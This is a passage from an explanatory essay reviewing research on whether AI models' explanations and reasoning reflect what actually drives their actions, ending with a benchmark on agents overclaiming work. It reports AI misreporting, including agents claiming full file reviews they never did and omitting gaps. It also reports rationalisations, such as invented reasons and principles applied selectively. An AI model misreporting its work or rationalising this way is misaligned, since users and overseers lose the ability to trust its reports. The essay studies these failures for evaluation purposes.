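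GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended reasoning and 0.04%, or two pairs, with it. The rate rose slightly when Claude could reason at much greater length, because it invented reasons for its answers to some questions it had previously declined to answer.

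The models may not have been rationalising in every case. The order of the names in a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and its reasoning could then be an honest account of those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that models sometimes kept their facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, for instance by changing a film's release date. They could also partly detect the lean towards an answer in a model's internal values before it began to reason. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

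Arcuschin and colleagues say they measure "behavioural faithfulness", which is necessary for faithfulness to the internal computation but doesn't guarantee it. A low rate on this test therefore doesn't establish that a model's explanations match its computation. The Claude model that wrongly claimed to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 would pass, because it would presumably reach 95 in either order.

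The test also measures something different from the planted-cue studies. For any particular influence,

P(unmentioned influence) = P(influence) × P(no mention | influence).

The planted-cue studies estimate the last term, because they count only cases in which the cue changed the answer. The reversed questions come closer to estimating the whole product for one influence, a preference for yes or no. A model can therefore do very well on them simply because that preference rarely decides its answers. This would explain how the same Claude model could omit 75% of the hints it used and contradict itself on only 0.04% of the pairs. It would also mean that newer models could score better by becoming harder to sway, without disclosing any more of what sways them.

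### Predicting what the model will do next

Both kinds of test only work when a model follows a bad cue or contradicts itself, so they reveal less about models that make fewer of these mistakes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues think the tests are becoming less useful for this reason, and say that planted cues no longer work on the most advanced models. The open models in Young's study still followed between 20% and 45% of hints on average, so planted cues do still work on some models.

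They instead ask whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model decides that a patient doesn't have heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. A reader should expect the answer to change for a patient of a different age. If it does, the explanation was useful.

Let A₀ be the proportion of such predictions a reader gets right after seeing only the original case and the model's answer, and A₁ the proportion after also reading the explanation. The explanation has raised accuracy by A₁ − A₀. The most it could have added is 1 − A₀, the proportion the reader was getting wrong. Dividing one by the other gives Normalized Simulatability Gain:

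NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. In 100 predictions, errors fall from 30 to 22, so the explanation removes 8 of the 30. The same increase from 0.90 to 0.98 would remove 8 of 10 errors, for an NSG of 0.80. An explanation that doesn't help scores 0, one that allows perfect prediction scores 1, and one that makes predictions worse scores below 0. NSG measures the net change, so an explanation that removes 8 errors might have corrected 12 predictions and spoiled 4.

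*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this measure to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs and self-driving-car dilemmas. Outside the dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from real data and differed in at most two features. Five models served as readers, and four of them were also among the 18. For GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's leading models in late 2025, the readers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, an NSG of 34.7%.

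Every model's explanations helped readers predict its answers, on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. Very small models did badly, but above a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Randomness in the models' answers can't account for most of the shortfall. For one Qwen model, a reader who knew its most likely answer to every altered question would have scored 77.8%, while readers given its explanations scored only 35.6%.

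Some results were much worse than the averages. NSG was 42.8% for the diabetes cases but only 6.0% for the dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made predictions considerably worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men, though its first explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

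GPT-5.2's principle resembles the argument about continents in the river example. The model applied the principle only when it supported one of the two outcomes, although it sounds like a general rule. A reader who believed the explanation would have made the wrong prediction, and all five readers predicted wrongly.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations did this, with the lowest rates among the larger models. The definition doesn't require the readers to have predicted correctly without the explanation, so the figure includes explanations that failed to prevent a shared mistake as well as those that caused one. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway, or the model may have given an unusual answer to the altered question.

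Another method tests whether a model can predict what would change its own decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt guided models with rationales, the explanations became more plausible, because the edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick out, but less faithful, because the edits changed the decision less often.

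### Whether another model's explanation would do as well

An explanation could help a reader without containing any information available only to the model that wrote it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer, such as Gemma instead of Qwen.

In every family, the models' own explanations scored higher than the substitutes, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. With them, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models.

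The other models were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the first model's, and weren't trying to work out how the first model had decided. An outside model that studied the first model's past choices might do better. Mayne and colleagues also point out that the remaining advantage need not come from introspection, since models may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

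Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the readers, which predicted a changed answer too often when they had no explanation. Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, and in 20.4% when it had the explanation. The researchers regard this as a useful correction, and I agree, but almost any confident explanation might have made the original answer seem more settled. Better readers had less of this bias and gained less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of about 23%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of about 34%.

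These results are good evidence that self-explanations help readers, but much weaker evidence that a model has information about its choice that others don't.

### Fitting a formula to a model's choices

Researchers can also estimate what drives a model from many of its choices, then compare that estimate with the reason it gives for each one. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models, each in two versions, choose between pairs of invented drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. The drugs were rated on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence, and each drug in a pair was better than the other on at least one of these. The model answered with a single line naming an option and the attribute it said had mattered most, such as "A. Safety."

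For each version and subject, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of one of two outcomes. Let p be the probability that the model chooses option A, and let each d be the number of levels by which A is better than B on one attribute, from −2 to 2. The formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where each β from β₁ to β₄ is a weight showing how strongly a difference in that attribute affects the choice, and β₀ allows for a general preference for A or B.

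Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.4 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, one level worse on safety, and equal on adherence. The right-hand side is 1.5 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.1, so p is about 0.75 and the formula predicts A. Efficacy contributes most to that prediction, so it is the inferred driver. If the language model answers "A. Durability.", its stated reason doesn't match the inferred driver.

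The formula predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time on problems left out of the fitting. The attribute a model named matched the inferred driver 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since they named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, in no more than 0.3% of cases when the researchers substituted it for durability. But a model that named any attribute favouring its choice would often match the driver by chance, because at most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option, and often only one or two do.

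The inferred driver is an estimate, and it can be wrong when the stated reason is right. In the 19.6% of cases where the formula predicted the wrong option, the inferred driver was an attribute favouring the option the model had rejected. No sensible reason for the model's actual choice could match that driver. These cases could account for about half of the disagreement between stated reasons and inferred drivers.

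When Freedman and Toni instead inferred the driver from the option the model had chosen, disagreement was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the two leading attributes were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where one was furthest ahead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of two similar influences was stronger. The single-line format adds to it by making the model choose one attribute when it could have named both in prose.

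The researchers checked the remaining disagreements by removing attributes. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred drivers differed, removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. Some of these changes were probably noise, since the models often chose differently when the researchers repeated or reordered a problem. Even so, the formula was clearly the better guide to what affected the choice. The stated attribute may often have influenced the choice too, but less strongly.

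Freedman and Toni also asked a copy of each model that had not made the choice to score how decisive each attribute was. The attribute it scored highest matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the original model's answer did. On this task, having made the choice gave a model no overall advantage in explaining it.

### How one agent could produce all these results

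Suppose a refund agent refuses 1,000 late requests, citing the dates every time. The dates are the real reason in 950 cases. In the other 50, the agent would have made an exception if not for a staff note.

A planted-cue test would cover only the 50 cases in which the note mattered and would show that the agent mentioned it in none of them. Comparing the stated reasons with the inferred drivers would show a match in 95% of cases. Readers who used the explanations to predict new decisions would usually be right, except when a customer had a note on file. The agent might never contradict itself on reversed questions, because these would not involve notes. All four results would correctly describe the same agent.

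The real figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't combine this neatly, but they are compatible for the same reason. The planted-cue studies concentrate on cases where the obvious reason for a choice isn't what drove it. The prediction and choice-fitting studies mostly use cases where the factors a sensible person would mention, such as a drug's efficacy, do drive the choice.

An NSG of 35% is therefore compatible with the rationalisation view. Like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, an agent that always cited the most obvious reason would be right whenever that reason was the real cause. The planted-cue results also don't rule out that self-explanations carry information, since an explanation can omit one influence and still be right about others.

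### A test that would separate the views

The two views make different predictions about decisions whose causes are hard to guess. A shop could test the views by replaying its refusals to find their causes, picking out the refusals that outside models failed to explain from the transcripts, and asking the agent about those.

A capable reader would then try to predict the results of further replays in three conditions: with no explanation, with the agent's explanation, and with an outside model's. If self-explanations are rationalisations, the agent's should help no more than the outside model's, and neither should help much. If the agent has information of its own, its explanation should have the greatest advantage here, because the outside model has no evidence to work from.

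The existing evidence leans towards the first result, at least for models without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the advantage of a model's own explanations was 4.6 points for breast cancer cases but only 0.9 for the moral dilemmas, where explanations were least reliable and a better account was most needed. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to the proposed test because they deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour. They found that explanations from two Qwen models without special training did not help readers predict the effects of edits, although Qwen models' explanations had helped considerably with the medical and business cases.

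That comparison isn't decisive. Karvonen and colleagues tested few models, and they studied long replies in ordinary conversations, which may be harder to explain than a yes-or-no diagnosis. They also didn't choose their cases by whether a closely related model could guess the cause.

A shop probably couldn't avoid the replays by looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, and none improved Claude's predictions about the two models they studied. The descriptions usually included both the item that an edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. Replays are also fairly cheap. A full investigation of one behaviour cost the researchers between one and two dollars.

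## Does the reasoning written before an action produce the action?

Most agents write some reasoning before they act, so the reasoning could help cause the action. The refund agent might write that 34 days is over the limit, and refuse because it wrote that. Or it might already have been set to refuse, in which case the text is a justification that happens to come first. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes, because comparing the reasoning with the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

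### Editing the reasoning

The standard tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters multiple-choice questions such as this one: 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so what percentage own at least four? The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that answer. Lanham and colleagues altered reasoning like this in four ways:

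- They cut it short after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the model already gave its final answer, it didn't need the rest of the text.
- They inserted an error and let the model carry on from there. If the answer changed, the model was probably using what it had written.
- They replaced the text with rows of dots, in case the model benefited only from the extra computation that goes with producing a longer text.
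- They had a language model reword it, in case the wording carried information that people can't see.

When 24% was changed to 20% in the television example, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Here the written steps clearly affected the answer. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy on any task, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. So where the reasoning helped, it seems to have helped because of its content.

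The variation probably arises because a model relies on written reasoning when it can't do the task without it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied less on written reasoning as they grew larger and as the sums became easier.

Inserting an error into the reasoning is a less reliable test for newer models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine open models with false mathematical facts, faulty steps and unrelated passages. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". A model that corrects an error in writing hasn't ignored the text, even though its answer stays the same. An unchanged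 answer is better evidence that the text didn't affect the answer if the model had to answer immediately.

Edited text can also be unlike anything the model would have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore favors resampling, in which the model rewrites its reasoning many times from a chosen point and researchers compare the versions that have some property with those that don't. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had smaller and less stable effects than resampling did.

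### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model could also settle on an answer before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five small models that had not been specially trained to reason. They used two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

They recorded a model's internal values at the last token before its reasoning began, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged these values over the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and over those it went on to answer "no", and took the difference:

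w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

This method, called a probe, predicts that a model is more likely to answer "yes" to a new question the more closely its internal values point in the direction w. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The probe scored at least 0.988 for every model on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. It scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped most.

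A high probe score doesn't show that the model had already settled on an answer. One question was whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have spoken into his iPhone. A probe could score well by detecting the mismatch between the iPhone and the date, while the model might still have needed to write something before it reached an answer.

Cox and colleagues therefore tried to change the answers by adding a multiple of w to the model's internal values while it wrote, a technique known as steering. This changed the answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. It also changed the reasoning. In one case, the model originally gave a true reason for rejecting a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. After steering, it accepted the sentence and justified this with an invented premise, that Messi was a basketball player. In another, the model correctly wrote that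 limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, but still concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

Such clear cases were in the minority. Cox and colleagues had a language model classify the texts, and in a sample of 200, it judged that 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. This incoherence became more common as the steering grew stronger. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that the steering may have partly pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" directly, because it continued while the model wrote its final answer.

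When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that implied the wrong answer, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms. A model can evidently have an answer before it writes any reasoning and still change it when the reasoning supports a different one. Similarly, the refund agent might refuse a refund if it wrote no reasoning, but pay if it wrote that the customer deserved an exception.

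Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that reasoning models can decide early whether to call a tool. They could predict the decision from a model's internal activations, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning. Changing those activations to steer the model reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

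Reasoning models may differ on this point. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Except on anachronisms, the probe was much less accurate than for the other models, and steering changed hardly any answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that such a model works out more of its answer in the text, because its training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. Esakkiraja and colleagues' results show that this isn't true of every reasoning model and every decision.

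### How much of the text comes too late

A model that starts without an answer may still settle on one long before it stops writing. Researchers test for this by interrupting the reasoning at many points and checking which answer the model would give. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that further reasoning leaves the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping the models at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% and hardly affected their performance. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that even on hard benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the model last changed its answer.

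The difficulty of the question also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares how early researchers can extract a model's answer with how early a reader could identify it from the text. It calls reasoning "performative" when the answer can be extracted well before the text reveals it. On its scale, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but only 0.012 on the much harder science questions of GPQA-D, where the text revealed the answer about as early as researchers could extract it.

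The end of a chain of thought, the part that looks most like an explanation, may have the least effect on the action. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tested models playing a board game and found that their reasoning drove their moves. However, intervening on the final paragraphs, which confirmed the chosen move, changed that move in no more than 2.1% of turns. The text that influenced the choice came earlier, where the model analysed particular moves.

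### An agent that knows a move is blocked

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same process in a simple agent. GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers knew the best move from every position, so they could examine whether a bad move came from misreading the grid or from failing to act on a correct reading.

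They estimated what the agent "believed" about its position, the key and the door by applying probes to its internal values. They then estimated how much it valued each possible state from the moves it tended to choose. The belief–action gap is the value the agent gives up, by its own estimated standards, when it makes the move it does:

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))].

Here a is the move the agent made, a′ ranges over all four moves, T(s, a) is the state that follows move a in state s, and g is the estimated value of that state. E is an average over the states the agent might believe it is in, weighted by their estimated probabilities. In a constructed example from the study, moving right is worth 2.47 on average and moving up is worth 3.95. The gap is therefore 1.48 for an agent that moves right and zero for one that moves up.

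Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the agent's moves and its estimated beliefs was 0.467 when it had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimated beliefs became less precise as it reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs but did not make its beliefs about the grid more precise.

That conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for moves made before and after reasoning. With four moves to choose from, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of new moves made before reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it. If the second set of values describes the agent better, that alone could shrink the gap. Less precise beliefs can also shrink it, because averaging over more positions tends to bring the values of different moves closer together. The expected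 loss compared with an agent that knew its exact state fell by less, from 0.681 to 0.582.

The timing of the decision is easier to measure. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made the agent choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through the text, after an average of six changes. When the agent later stated its move explicitly, the preference had almost always settled already, typically 523 tokens earlier. But the agent had rarely chosen a move before it started reasoning. In 63% of decisions, the preference settled only when or after a candidate move first appeared in the text.

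Correct information didn't always prevent a bad choice. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the agent moved into a wall or other barrier, yet correctly said the way was blocked when they asked about the cell in that direction. They asked in a separate run of the model, so the question may have brought out information that the agent hadn't used when it moved. Three cases are also too few to show how common this is, but a broader result is consistent with them. When the agent's preferred move changed during reasoning, its answers to questions about the grid switched between right and wrong in only 2.1% of cases.

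Okcu and colleagues then gave the agent one grid together with reasoning it had written for another. Forced to choose at once, it assigned a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that fitted the reasoning, and only 0.13–0.17 to the move it had originally made on the grid it was shown. Adding one sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct changed its preference every time when its confidence in its eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. These figures measure how strongly the text influences an immediate choice. They probably overstate how easily it would mislead an agent that could keep reasoning and recheck the grid.

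### Files with changing locks

In the grid, the agent could see everything it needed at each step. In real use, agents often have to work out the current situation from a long history, such as when a customer changes an order twice and then asks about it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small test of this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B in *Computation, Not Memory*.

The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log into an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. At the start, it sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program switches the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. If beta.log was locked at the start and the program has switched it once, the agent has to infer that it is now unlocked. The history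 stays in the prompt, so the agent always has the information it needs to work out which files are locked.

Both models can either reason first or write a command directly. Mouseli and Moayedi counted the attempts to move or delete a file that was still in the logs folder and calculated the share that targeted a locked file. For Qwen3-8B, this violation rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it. The reasoning agents weren't just being cautious, since Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without.

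The ranges reflect how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt, which had little effect. When Mouseli and Moayedi deleted all of Qwen3-8B's previous reasoning before each new command, the violation rate was only 0.5 percentage points higher than when they kept it, and that difference could be due to chance. Keeping the reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, reducing the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

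Old notes can also mislead an agent. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then had the program lock the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the file in 31 of them when it could see its notes, and in 10 when it couldn't. With fresh reasoning, it responded more to the change, but still tried to move the file in 21 cases when its notes were visible.

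An agent that reasons also does more computation, so these comparisons can't show that the content of the reasoning mattered. To test whether the content mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi saved 400 prompts per model and inserted different text before the next command. The table shows the share of attempts that targeted a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
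| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning for this prompt | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Most of these percentages come from about 25 to 60 attempts, so small differences mean little. But the model's own reasoning was far better than anything else, and dots were no better than nothing.

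Surprisingly, when given the state table, both models could say almost perfectly which files were locked, yet still tried to move files that the table listed as locked. Qwen3-8B largely stopped checking files (18 checks instead of 155) and tried to move nearly twice as many. Its violation rate per attempt fell, but the number of violations rose from 21 to 32.

Reasoning therefore seems to apply the rule to the facts as well as work out what the facts are. In the original episodes without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations involving log files concerned a file whose last stated value was "locked" and hadn't changed since. The agent had the right fact in its prompt and acted against it, so an accurate record of the facts in the prompt wouldn't by itself show that they governed the agent's action.

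### Actions that follow borrowed reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped reasoning between nearly identical situations. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and had the model reason about each. Qwen3-8B never tried to move the locked file when it used the reasoning it had written for that history. When they gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version instead, it tried in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it really was unlocked (45). When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history affected whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

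Qwen3.5-9B behaved much like Qwen3-8B except when the background program switched the lock during the episode. In that case, Qwen3-8B still followed borrowed reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs with borrowed reasoning and 7 with its own. Two models of similar size from the same developer can therefore depend on their reasoning to different degrees on the same task.

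Some sentences have no effect on the action, even in reasoning that influences it. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about whether a file was locked, the edit affected whether the agent moved that file in just one pair. After one such edit, the text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with a decision not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. The agent seems to have followed the plan at the end of the reasoning, regardless of the facts given for it. But the model had written that plan before the edit, so the original facts may have shaped it.

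The same could be true of the refund agent. If somebody changed "34 days" to "24 days" in its finished reasoning and left the words "so I will refuse", it might well refuse anyway. The date could still have mattered, because it might have led the agent to write that it would refuse. To test this, the shop would have to change the date before the agent started to reason.

### Text that causes an action and leaves out a driver

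Replacing or editing the reasoning can show whether the text affects the action, but not why the agent wrote that text. Suppose the refund agent writes a strict argument about dates and refuses a refund, but would pay if the shop replaced the argument with a lenient one. The shop could correctly conclude that the reasoning produced the refusal, but it still wouldn't know whether the note led the agent to argue strictly.

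Zaman and Srivastava's professor hint worked partly through reasoning that never mentioned it. Macar and colleagues found that unmentioned hints have a subtle, cumulative effect on the reasoning, which persists after researchers remove the hint. A chain of thought can therefore be one cause of an action and still be a poor guide to the others.

The shop could measure how much of the note's effect passed through the reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava did for the hint. If most of it did, a careful reader might notice that the agent argued more strictly about customers with notes, but if the effect bypassed the reasoning, reading the reasoning would not reveal it.

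### Testing frontier agents

The grid and file-lock studies used models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. The best current agents are far more capable and may not depend on their reasoning to the same degree. A stronger model could probably keep track of four locks without writing anything, and in the file-lock test, reasoning had a smaller effect for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (11.5 percentage points) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (20.5). Training may weaken the dependence further. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) reports that training agents on reasoning also makes their actions easier to predict from the prompt alone, and that conflicting reasoning becomes less able to change those actions as training continues.

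But businesses give stronger agents harder work. An agent that spends hours on a software project may rely on its reasoning as much as a small model does with four files. This reliance depends on how hard the task is for the particular model, so a useful test would include both decisions that the agent gets right without reasoning and decisions that it usually gets wrong.

At each decision, researchers could save the agent's full context and make a copy with one fact changed, such as a file permission or a delivery date. The agent would reason about both versions, and the researchers would then swap the two pieces of reasoning. They should sample many actions in each condition, with the tools connected to a copy of the real system so that a mistaken payment or deletion does no harm. In some runs, they should also let the agent continue reasoning, because an agent that notices the discrepancy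 and goes back to check depends less on the swapped reasoning than one that acts on it.

Outsiders mostly can't run this test on closed models. They would need to read and replace the agent's full reasoning, but a log like the one from Codex contains only a short summary and an encrypted block. The developers could run the test themselves or give an outside auditor enough access to run it.

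## Do agents report truthfully what they did?

An agent's account of its actions is easier to check than its account of its reasons. The shop can check the refund agent's claim that it looked up the delivery date against a log of its tool calls, but has to replay the decision to check the claim that it refused because of the date. Work reports consist mostly of claims about actions and results, such as "I read every file" or "the tests pass", so researchers can compare them with a log line by line.

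### Files that agents say they read

*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) summarises OverclaimBench, a test that *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes in full. In each of its five scenarios, an agent reviews a collection of 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief. For example, it might audit the security of a billing service or vet 240 mathematical proofs. The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review. Nothing obstructs the work, and even the largest collection fits within the context window of every proprietary model in the test.

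A file counts as opened if the output of the agent's tool calls contains at least one line that appears in no other file, which is a lenient standard. If an agent left files unopened, a language model classified its report by whether the agent claimed a full review, admitted the gap or didn't mention it. The researchers call both the false claims and the omissions "misleading".

Each of the 12 models ran 20 times on each scenario, except that Gemini refused the three involving code. Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. The table gives the number of runs in each category.

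| Model | Runs | Left files unopened | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
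| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 5 made the most extreme false claim, reporting that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. Grok rarely made such claims but usually didn't mention what it had skipped. A true report can also mislead. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the agent's context. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, reported that it had read only 74 of the proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the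 main gap in what I'm telling you".

The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a switched-off fraud alarm. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Those reviews were worse because of the skipped reading, not the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many admissions came from the proof scenario, where the defects were generally harder to spot. But their users knew about the gap and could arrange another review.

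These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. They also scored the agents leniently, counting a claim to have read everything as true if the agent had opened every file, even though 17.8% of the runs that did so read less than half the lines.

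### Why agents might overclaim

The researchers suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task. A grader that sees only a convincing summary can't check whether the agent did the work, and may give a lower score to an agent that admits to skipping some. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and agents' reports would differ from their actions only when users set longer tasks.

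OverclaimBench doesn't test either explanation. The first has some outside support, since OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained a later model, GPT-5, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may have helped on impossible tasks, but it evidently did not make these models disclose gaps in tasks they could have finished.

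Agents might also skip files because there are too many for one agent, so the researchers tested whether sharing the work would help. They ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring the main agent to delegate to helper agents (subagents) in half the runs and forbidding this in the rest. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 93.8% of the time with subagents, compared with 80.7% without them.

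Users were not necessarily worse off. Far fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents (195 of 600, compared with 342), so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 30%. The reviews that remained incomplete may also have differed from those that were incomplete without subagents. A main agent that receives only a subagent's summary may not know what the subagent skipped, and could then pass on a false claim that nothing in its context contradicts. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

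### Reports from real projects

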